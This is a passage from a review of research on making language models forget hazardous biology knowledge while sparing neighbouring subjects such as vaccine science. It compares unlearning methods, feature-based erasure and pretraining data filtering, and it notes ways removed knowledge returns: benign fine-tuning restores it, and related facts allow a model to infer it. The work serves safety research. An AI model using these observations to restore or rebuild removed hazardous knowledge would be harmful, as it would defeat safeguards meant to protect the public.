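Paid workers broadly agreed with the ranking when one article was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, picking the nearer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they did no better than chance. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad groups of articles but not for individual ranks. It measures closeness in meaning, as computed by a separate embedding model, not closeness inside the model under test.

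Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance from the WMDP topics. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near those topics, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered as distance grew.

How far the damage reached depended on the method. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics got further from the target. Accuracy fell steeply at every distance with GradDiff, which raises the prediction loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, and with TAR, which also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. RR and PB&J, which act on activations, barely reduced accuracy on distant topics. In general, the methods that suppressed the target most also did the most damage far from it.

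Rinberg and colleagues found nearly the same curves in other models, although they repeated the test with only two methods, ELM in three more model families and RMU in one. So closeness in meaning predicts where the damage will be greatest, but its size and reach depend largely on the method. The damage also changed with the length of training. Across eight saved stages, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, but with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

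The effect of closeness may be stronger than these curves show. The methods target all the WMDP topics at once, and the same article can appear in the lists for several of them, so each question counts at nearly eight different distances on average. An article that ranks 300th for anthrax may rank third for smallpox, and any damage to it then appears at both distances. This makes distant topics look more damaged than they are, which flattens the curve. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but didn't use it.

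### Do the nearest neighbours really survive?

Accuracy fell much less on the questions closest to the WMDP topics than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings instead of the underlying concept. If they are right, unlearning affects the closest questions too little, and a developer who checks only the WMDP score will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

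But distance can't be the whole explanation, because a gap appears even when a generated question is about the same topic as a WMDP question. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to test specialised knowledge with some potential for harm. Claude wrote its questions from the main facts in an encyclopedia article, which for the anthrax bacterium might include its shape or who first identified it. A precise method should preserve such facts, and they may also be harder to remove because they appear so often in training data.

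The generated questions are also easier to guess. The correct answer is B or C in 82% of them, and C alone in 44%. A model that had lost all its knowledge could still score 44% by always choosing C, compared with 25% by guessing on WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues note this bias and say it doesn't affect a comparison of the same questions before and after unlearning. But it could, if unlearning changes which letter a model chooses when guessing. The bias also affects the comparison with WMDP.

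Some of the articles ranked as nearest neighbours aren't closely related. The article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, was about an album of the same name. Rank also exaggerates small differences among the nearest articles, and the gap looks much smaller when Rinberg and colleagues plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank.

They argue that question quality can't explain the gap, because quality didn't vary with distance in their tests with paid workers. However, those tests compared generated questions only with one another, not with the experts' questions. Other evidence, from tests with human-written questions, suggests that the source does matter. According to its creators, RMU trains on research papers and never on the WMDP questions, so it can't be suppressing the questions' exact wording. In Zephyr, it also lowered accuracy as far on the withheld questions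 as on the public ones, and almost to chance on introductory virology.

Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how Claude wrote its questions. Researchers could find out how much by having Claude write questions from the papers in the forget set and checking whether accuracy on those questions falls as far as it does on WMDP.

### Does overlap inside the model cause the damage?

RippleBench compares different topics within one model. Topics close to hazardous biology share its vocabulary and style as well as its subject, so their losses don't show that overlap inside the model is the cause. A better test would keep the topics the same and change how much they overlap inside the model.

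In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran such a test. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. They counted medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment as adjacent subjects, and all other articles formed the retain set.

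To vary the overlap, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking, a training technique that other researchers developed to remove knowledge. In each layer, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change. For a random tenth of the other articles, the technique switches off the reserved heads and units so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Each model trained with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps, and normally before that. Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved weights in place after training and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

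To check whether masking had separated the subjects, they then averaged the last layer's activations over each text and compared the biology texts with the others using three statistical measures of separation. Biology became more separate by all three measures as masking increased. The largest jump came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an evenly spaced scale.

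Next they applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the prediction loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while lowering it on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much the loss on other text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

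| Method | Damage to retained subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | More, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

This is the best evidence so far that overlap inside a model causes damage. The six models differed only in their training procedure. The data and unlearning methods were the same, and biology is equally close to medicine in meaning for all of them.

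For close neighbours, however, the evidence comes mostly from WGA, the only method that gave a clear result on the adjacent subjects. These subjects are the best stand-in for vaccine science because they are closest to biology and none of the methods protected them by training on them. RMU did so little damage of any kind that the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where the knowledge is stored, because the technique is designed to concentrate a subject in a few weights. Unlearning might then be easier because fewer weights need to change, even if the activations overlapped as much as before. The six models also had different losses before unlearning, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not mean that each lost the same amount of knowledge.

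Wybitul and colleagues also trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated each unlearning run five times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the separated models, although its measurements put it with the entangled ones.

The models are tiny by current standards. Biology is also a broad subject, and separating it from history is probably much easier than separating hazardous virology from vaccine science. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could still answer questions, so a fourfold difference in loss may not mean a fourfold difference in the number of facts forgotten.

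### Which individual facts are most at risk?

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) looked at single facts, mostly about well-known people. For each fact the model should keep, Xu and colleagues measured its distance from the forget set in the model's own activations. After unlearning, the model's answers changed more for the closer facts. This agrees with the masking experiment, but the study measured the distances rather than setting them, so the closer facts may also have differed in other ways.

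The distances changed by only 1.1% on average during unlearning in one check, so a developer could measure them beforehand to find out which facts need the most protection.

Their comparison of methods on Llama 3 8B shows that MMLU, a broad exam, is a poor measure of how unlearning affects closely related knowledge. The scores for facts measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces, out of 100. The MMLU score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

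| Method | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) and its variant SimNPO treat the answers to be forgotten as answers that people dislike. The more these methods removed from the target, the more its neighbours lost, while MMLU changed by less than a point. But a weak method can still harm neighbours a lot relative to what it removes. With gradient ascent, neighbours lost almost as much as the target (7.8 points against 8.5), whereas with NPO they lost about a third as much (15.5 against 45.4).

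### Are well-connected facts harder to forget?

Damage to related knowledge is a failure of specificity. Closeness might also make unlearning less effective, if facts with many connections to other knowledge are harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2026) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using Harry Potter and the US senators of 2000 to 2010 as subjects, in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

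They drew a graph for each subject that linked people, places and events mentioned together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. Each question then received a score for how connected its contents were:

score = Σ (number of times the question mentions an entity) × 0.85^(steps from that entity to the nearest central one)

A question that mentions Harry, who is a central character, and someone two steps away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. So the score measures connections within the subject to be forgotten, not that subject's overlap with the knowledge to be kept.

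Before unlearning, the models answered questions with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. What happened next depended on the method:

- WHP retrains the model to continue text about the subject with generic alternatives. The correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to survive.
- Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing answers on the retain set, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25. Well-connected facts were now *less* likely to survive.

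The reversal appeared in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. WHP may leave the stored knowledge largely intact and mainly change the model's output. If this is right, connections make a fact harder to remove only when the method doesn't disrupt the weights that hold those connections.

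Shah and colleagues also tried to show that connectedness causes the difference. They rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities without changing what was asked, and compared the share of correct answers before and after.

| Change to the question | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The changes go in the predicted directions, but the starting accuracies don't fit the prediction. After gradient ascent, the models got 13% of the low-scoring questions right and 37% of the high-scoring ones, whereas a negative correlation predicts higher accuracy on the low-scoring questions. Naming more entities also gives the model more clues, which could explain the increase under WHP. The extra clues can't explain the decrease under gradient ascent, where the added names may trigger the suppression.

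The causal claim is therefore doubtful, and the negative correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The study gives a reason not to assume that well-connected knowledge always resists removal, but it doesn't show that gradient ascent suits hazardous biology. If hazardous facts share weights with one another, they probably share some with ordinary biology too, and Shah and colleagues didn't measure damage to closely related subjects.

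### Similar wording matters too

So far "neighbour" has mostly meant a related subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that questions with similar wording can lose more. They unlearned facts about ten prominent people and, in a separate test, about fictitious authors. If the model had to forget J. K. Rowling, for example, they would check three kinds of question:

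- Questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain.
- Questions about people with a direct connection to her, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films.
- Questions worded like those in the forget set but about someone unrelated, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To find similar wording, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and organisations with placeholders and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another:

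similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer question)

"When was [person] born?" has a similarity of 1 to itself, whoever the person is. Its similarity to "Where was [person] born?" is about 0.92, because changing one into the other takes two edits and the longer question has 24 characters.

The similarly worded questions lost the most accuracy, and they lost even more when there was also a shared profession or a direct connection. One possible explanation is that when the forget set contains many questions of the form "When was X born?", training can lower the probability of all the correct answers by making the model worse at giving a date after any question of that form.

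Questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact, so the shared relation, date of birth, may contribute to this result as much as the words do. Chang and Lee ran paraphrasing tests and compared the weight changes that different questions required, and they take both as evidence that wording plays a role.

The comparison may also underestimate the damage to connected subjects. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, point out that Chang and Lee counted two subjects as connected only if their Wikipedia pages linked to each other. The historian Benedetto Varchi's page links to Florence, where he was born, but Florence's page doesn't link back. Chang and Lee also included only people, so their test would miss a birthplace, even though forgetting where someone was born could easily affect what a model knows about the city.

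Wording also affects whether unlearned knowledge comes back. Further training on harmless text can restore it, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with sentence structure similar to the unlearned text did this more reliably than text on the same topic. The paper attributes this to similarly structured texts producing similar activations and similar weight updates.

These findings fit the idea that damage depends on closeness inside the model, since shared wording can make activations and weight changes overlap just as a shared subject can. They contradict the idea that damage depends only on how related two subjects are. Nelson Mandela has little to do with J. K. Rowling, yet a question about his birthday can be at greater risk than one about another novelist. An embedding of the topic alone will therefore miss some of the facts at risk.

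For hazardous biology, the style of a research paper may play the same role as a question template. RMU's forget set consisted of papers and its retain set of encyclopedia text, so a paper on vaccine safety resembles the forget set in both subject and style. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and style by writing the same vaccine facts as a paper abstract and as an encyclopedia entry, then measuring how much RMU disturbs the model's activations on each.

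## Can better methods spare close neighbours after training?

RMU's retain set did nothing specific to protect introductory virology, so an obvious improvement is to add close neighbours to it. Other researchers have changed where the forgotten content goes inside the model, or tried to remove it in smaller pieces. All three approaches have improved results in some tests. But preserving the neighbours used in training is only weak evidence that a method will preserve others.

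### Training on the neighbours

In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built retain sets from close neighbours. They chose 20 subjects with popular Wikipedia pages for a model to forget. For each one, they picked ten people whose pages and the subject's page linked to each other. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers from all the pages. The models trained on 80% of the questions about neighbours, and the researchers kept 10% for the final test.

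Their method combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set and a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with five of the subjects, one at a time. With NPO alone, the retention score fell from 51.2 to 0. Adding retain training kept it at 46.6. Adding the weight penalty raised the forgetting score from 82.6 to 87.8 and left retention unchanged. When the retain set contained only general instructions and no neighbours, the models forgot roughly as much but retained much less.

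The test questions were new, but about the same people as the training questions. The retention score also measures more than how much knowledge the model kept. In Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the score rose from 34.9 before unlearning to 49.4 afterwards, so the model must have learned something from the retain set, perhaps just how to answer this type of question.

Nobody has a list of ten neighbours for hazardous biology. Xu and colleagues, who found that facts closer to the forget set changed more, let the measured distances decide which facts to practise. They rank all n retain examples from nearest to farthest and sample each one in proportion to

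w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/(αn))

where α is the share of examples that count as near and β is the largest extra weight. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, for example, training would use the nearest example about three times as often as any example outside the nearest fifth.

They added this sampling to RULE, an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning, along with two changes meant to improve forgetting. One penalises the words that reveal a forgotten fact, and the other spreads the model's probability over many alternatives to those words. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and again measure overlap with the correct answer's wording.

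| Method | Facts to forget, PPO | Neighbours, PPO | Facts to forget, GRPO | Neighbours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| With both forgetting changes | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| With neighbour sampling as well | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Neighbour sampling recovered about six points on the neighbours and reduced forgetting by at most half a point, so it improves the trade-off. But scores on the neighbours were still 16 to 20 points below the original model's. Sampling also can't protect a fact that isn't in the retain set, however close it is to the target.

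### Forgetting one kind of fish

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for very close neighbours and tests it mainly on image classifiers. One classifier sorts small photographs into 20 broad groups, each containing five kinds of object. The researchers wanted it to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish but still recognise the other four kinds in that group, such as sharks and rays.

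The method has two stages. The first raises the loss on aquarium fish while keeping the loss on the 95 kinds outside the fish group at its original level. It doesn't constrain the loss on the other fish, which usually rises too. The second stage trains on the other fish to repair this damage, but removes the part of each update that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on those 95 kinds. This is the perpendicular push from the geometry, applied to changes in the weights.

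At first, the second stage made the classifier recognise some pictures of aquarium fish again, because it held only their average loss fixed. Suppose two of these pictures each have a loss of 5, so the classifier gets both wrong. An update could lower one loss to 0 and raise the other to 10, which would keep the average at 5 but let the classifier recognise the first picture. This tends to happen with the pictures most like the other fish.

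Cheng and colleagues therefore also limit changes to the whole distribution of losses. They sort the N losses from before the second stage (aᵢ) and those from the current model (bᵢ), and compare them in order:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

In the example this comes to 25, so the method would resist the update. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new pictures for the original classifier, four earlier methods and the two-stage method.

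| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| Munba | 31.7 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The two-stage method nearly removed the trade-off here, but some of it remained. Without the limit on the distribution of losses, accuracy on the other fish was 87.0%, but accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 14.3%. DELETE preserved almost everything except the other fish, which shows that an average over all retained classes can be badly misleading.

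The results were weaker on portraits of celebrities. The classifier sorted faces by sex and by whether the person was smiling, and Cheng and colleagues erased a subgroup of women who differed from the rest of their class only in age and glasses. Accuracy on that subgroup fell from 81.4% to 25.5%, roughly chance, but accuracy on the rest of the class also fell, from 89.9% to 75.1%.

In both experiments the researchers named the neighbours in advance and trained on them. The new pictures were of the same kinds of fish and faces, so the experiments don't show what happens to neighbours left out of training.

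The fish classifier may not have forgotten much either. A classifier trained without aquarium fish would probably still label many of them as fish, because they look like fish. To get 98% of them wrong and most other fish right, the network has to distinguish aquarium fish from other fish. Cheng and colleagues say they wanted the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, not a copy of a model trained without it. The difference matters for dangerous knowledge, because a model that can still identify the material may still contain it.

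### Choosing where forgotten content goes

When developers make an image model forget a concept, the choice of substitute affects how much its neighbours suffer. RMU makes no such choice, because its direction is random. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, move the activations of hazardous text toward those of ordinary text instead. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the model on general Wikipedia text, collect the activations at one layer and keep 5,000 widely spaced ones as "anchors".
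2. For each token of hazardous text, find the few anchors most similar to its activation (three in the main experiment).
3. Train the model to turn the activation toward those anchors.
4. One layer higher, penalise any change to the activations on Wikipedia text.

If u is the activation of a hazardous token and rⱼ is one of its nearest anchors, the third step minimises

Σ αⱼ (1 − cos(u, rⱼ))

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar anchors. The model updates the anchors as it trains.

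Ling and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model can still answer a harmless question when something hazardous appears nearby in the prompt, which they call forget-adjacent utility. In the hardest test, a WMDP question and its answer come before an MMLU question, and only the second answer counts. In Zephyr-7B, RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU alone but only 29.4% after a hazardous example, where guessing gives 25%. RA² scored 56.6% and 43.0%. Averages over ten runs were similar:

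| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

RMU probably fails because attention copies information from the scrambled tokens of the first question into the second. Even a mild cue can trigger the failure. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered "chlorophyll", but it produced nonsense when the prompt began with a note that it came from a biosecurity review. The RA² model answered correctly both times.

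The best evidence that the destination matters is a test in which Ling and colleagues pushed hazardous activations away from the anchors instead of toward them, at the same strength. Zephyr lost about as much hazardous biology knowledge (31.3% against 31.9%) and kept its MMLU score, but its accuracy after a hazardous example was 25.9%, compared with 44.6% when they pushed toward the anchors.

RA² still has a trade-off, and a steep one. The researchers increased the strength of the pull in Zephyr and left everything else alone:

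| Strength | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| 0.0100 | 31.9 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 0.0133 | 29.5 | 56.1 | 32.6 |

The last step lowered the hazardous biology score by only 2.4 more points, but it lowered the score on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one by 12 points. At that setting, RA² was barely better than RMU.

RA² is also less distinctive than the comparison with RMU suggests. On Qwen3-8B, a hazardous example lowered RA²'s score by 16.0 points and RMU's by only 12.8, so RA² scored higher because it had kept more of its general ability to begin with. In a separate experiment on Zephyr, NPO scored 45.3% after a hazardous example, slightly better than RA² alone, with about the same amount of forgetting, though it lost about two more points on MMLU. Adding the anchors to NPO raised its score after a hazardous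 example to 49.1% and its MMLU score from 54.2% to 57.3%, so the anchors seem useful even though they aren't the only way to avoid RMU's failure.

In these tests, "adjacent" means only that the harmless question comes near a hazardous one in the prompt. Its subject can be anything, and published examples include algebra and accounting. The researchers didn't train on these questions, which makes them a fair test of new material, but not of neighbouring knowledge such as vaccine science. RA² may not protect that knowledge at all. As with RMU, training may affect a passage about vaccines in the same way as the hazardous papers, turning its activations toward general Wikipedia text. The model would then stay coherent but lose what it knew about vaccines.

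### Splitting activations into smaller features

If hazardous virology and vaccine science share a direction, a developer might do better with smaller units than whole subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each with its own direction:

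x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is never negative and is zero for most features on any given text. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ Σ fᵢ, which keeps few features active. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active. Because there are more features than dimensions, the autoencoder can give separate features to concepts that overlap in the model.

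A larger autoencoder often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A single feature for viruses might become separate features for influenza, vaccines and smallpox. Narrower features could help with removing a narrow subject, but the penalty on active features can cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

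Suppose a text about smallpox contains a general virus part and a smallpox part, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. Using a separate feature for each part would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along their sum would need a strength of √2, so its penalty would be only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours building the general virus part into the smallpox feature and leaving the virus feature inactive on smallpox texts. Removing the virus feature would then miss smallpox, while removing the smallpox feature would also delete general knowledge of viruses from those texts.

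### Can a set of features isolate a narrow concept?

Even a perfect training procedure has limits. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples in activation space. In the standard autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all active is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

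For a finite set of examples, a group of features can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if no other example lies inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples. If hazardous texts lie at 0 and 2 on a line and a vaccine text lies at 1, any convex region that contains both hazardous texts also contains the vaccine text, so adding more boundaries won't help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature splitting isn't a universal solution, particularly for separating a child concept from the rest of its parent.

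The developer could still use one group of features for the text at 0 and another for the text at 2, but would have to find every such group. A space with thousands of dimensions also has far more room to separate examples than a line does. The theory shows whether suitable features could exist, but not whether training would find them.

Some evidence suggests that developers do miss relevant features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied steering with features in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Developers usually rank features by how differently they activate on texts with and without a behaviour, then combine the top few hundred. When Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from the top 150, some of the random sets steered better. Some features far down the ranking also had directions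 very similar to the one a linear probe learned for the behaviour, probably because the same concept had been split across several features.

The method starts with the highest-ranked features, then adds the features with the most similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. It improved success rates for sentiment, detoxification and conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge, but mostly by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was on detoxification in Llama, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

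The added features are meant to be fragments of the target, not separate concepts to preserve. Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency but not the effect on related concepts. Using the same approach for erasure could be risky, because a feature close to "smallpox" might be another fragment of that concept or a separate one, such as "smallpox vaccine", and cosine similarity alone can't distinguish the two.

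As with probes, a feature that recognises a concept may not control what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both properties in Gemma 2 and found that few features had both. Features in early layers mostly recognised input, while those in late layers were more likely to affect output. On *AXBENCH*, features at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.293 out of 2 without selection and 0.546 after Arad and colleagues discarded those with little effect on the output. An instruction in the prompt scored 1.075. Discarding a feature presumably also removes its concept from the test, so some of the gain may come from keeping concepts that are easier to steer.

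### Erasing knowledge with features

To erase knowledge from a model, *CRISP* (2025) selects features that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set, then trains the model to suppress them when it processes the forget set. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) adds a classifier that decides when to intervene, and reports a better balance between forgetting and usefulness than leading methods that retrain the weights. The classifier has to distinguish hazardous virology from vaccine science, so this approach may only shift the difficulty of separating close neighbours to the classifier.

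In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) choose features by their effect on the output. Their method, PISCES, selects features that strongly raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then finds the model's MLP weights that contain those features and edits the weights to reverse them.

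PISCES was compared with other methods on concepts such as Harry Potter and guns. The figures below are for Gemma 2 2B on open-ended questions, with accuracy given as a percentage of the original model's.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 |

PISCES and ELM erased about the same amount, but PISCES preserved 30 points more of the similar subjects. This is good evidence that a precise edit can improve the trade-off. PISCES's advantage over RMU is less certain because their error ranges for similar subjects overlap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES depends on the autoencoder having coherent features for the concept, which it may not have for a rare technical subject.

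Using features doesn't guarantee precision. Suslik and colleagues compared *CRISP* with RMU on 18 concepts, and tried adding their own method, EMBER, to each. EMBER edits the token embeddings. It breaks them down into shared components, finds those related to the concept and subtracts them from a small set of tokens, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Accuracy in Gemma 2 2B was as follows, in percent:

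| Method | Erased concept, multiple choice | Similar subjects, multiple choice | Erased concept, open-ended | Similar subjects, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 12.0 | 63.8 |
| *CRISP* | 32.9 | 70.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 |
| *CRISP* with EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 10.1 | 69.1 |

*CRISP* erased more than RMU but did not spare similar subjects any better. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU erased more, and the two again did about equally well on similar subjects (76.6% and 78.0% on multiple choice).

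Adding EMBER to either method in Gemma improved both multiple-choice scores. On open-ended questions, it spared similar subjects far better but erased the target concept slightly less thoroughly. Suslik and colleagues argue that methods that ignore the embeddings have to edit the other layers too aggressively, which would explain why adding another edit reduces the damage. The choice of what to subtract also mattered, since EMBER alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concept to 49.4%, while adding noise to the same tokens left it at 62.2%.

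RMU's results also show how much a comparison depends on settings. On open-ended questions in Gemma 2 2B, RMU kept 77.2% of the original accuracy on similar subjects in one study and scored 46.0% in the other, where it also erased much more. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different concepts and scoring, but a method can easily look precise because someone tuned it to erase less.

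Suslik and colleagues didn't train on the similar subjects. Their neutral texts came from Wikipedia at large, so this is a harder test than Choi and colleagues' or the fish experiment. But the similar subjects still had some influence, because the team chose each method's settings using a score that included accuracy on them.

EMBER may also have benefited from the choice of concepts. It edits only tokens that appear in texts about the concept and not in the neutral texts. Harry Potter has many of these tokens, such as "Hogwarts", while hazardous virology probably has far fewer.

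## Can dangerous knowledge be kept apart from benign knowledge during training?

All the methods so far start with a trained model that has learned both the dangerous knowledge and the benign knowledge closely related to it. A developer can also act earlier, by controlling which texts the model is trained on or which weights those texts update. This avoids the need to separate the two kinds of knowledge afterwards, but someone still has to decide which texts are dangerous, and for some facts the right answer depends on the reader.

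### One fact with two uses

Knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps researchers design vaccines, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use.

Dual use is a different problem from entanglement. Entangled pieces of knowledge overlap inside the model, but a better method might remove one and keep the other, and the controlled experiment on Wikipedia models suggests that training can make them easier to separate. A dual-use fact is a single piece of knowledge with both benign and dangerous uses. In the geometric account, the directions a and b are then identical, so the difference a − b is zero and provides no direction to steer in, however many examples are used.

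In earlier experiments, when RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge, scores on introductory virology collapsed too. Part of that loss may have been unavoidable, because questions in the two tests can depend on the same facts.

A model may also rebuild removed knowledge from what remains. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model can combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. A developer who removes only the conclusion leaves these pieces in place, and can't remove them without losing their benign uses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found, on a small scale, that erased facts could be inferred from related ones. The problem probably gets worse as models get better at reasoning.

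Few experiments deal with either limit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that attempts to define unacceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They set the problem aside and use the WMDP biology questions to define what to remove.

### Leaving hazardous text out

The simplest way to keep a model from learning something is to remove it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in up to three steps:

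1. A language model read the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stayed in the data.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled texts, judged the remaining documents and removed those it considered hazardous.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens that included more specialised material. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. Their weak filter treated the web text in the same way, but used the classifier to check the later documents that the word list had flagged. The classifier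 cleared almost half of these, so the weak filter removed only 5.0% of the later documents.

The filters removed much harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) puts the precision of this filtering at 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is benign. Precision is probably even lower on web text. If 44% of the removed web documents had been hazardous, expert-level dual-use biology would make up almost 4% of the web text, which is hard to believe.

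Filtering removed much of the hazardous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on WMDP biology. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered accuracy less than did circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to what a model knows, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A model that knows no hazardous biology but can still compare four answers might score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The earlier scores of about 30% after RMU may therefore reflect damage to the model's ability to process the question, as well as lost knowledge.

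O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in subjects unrelated to biology. They also tested benign knowledge with high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. That makes sense for testing general biology, but it excludes the benign subjects closest to the dangerous ones. One of the listed terms was "pathogen", so the strong filter must have removed a good deal of text about vaccines. The finding that filtering causes almost no loss therefore applies to distant subjects and is little evidence about vaccine science.

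### How long does the ignorance last?

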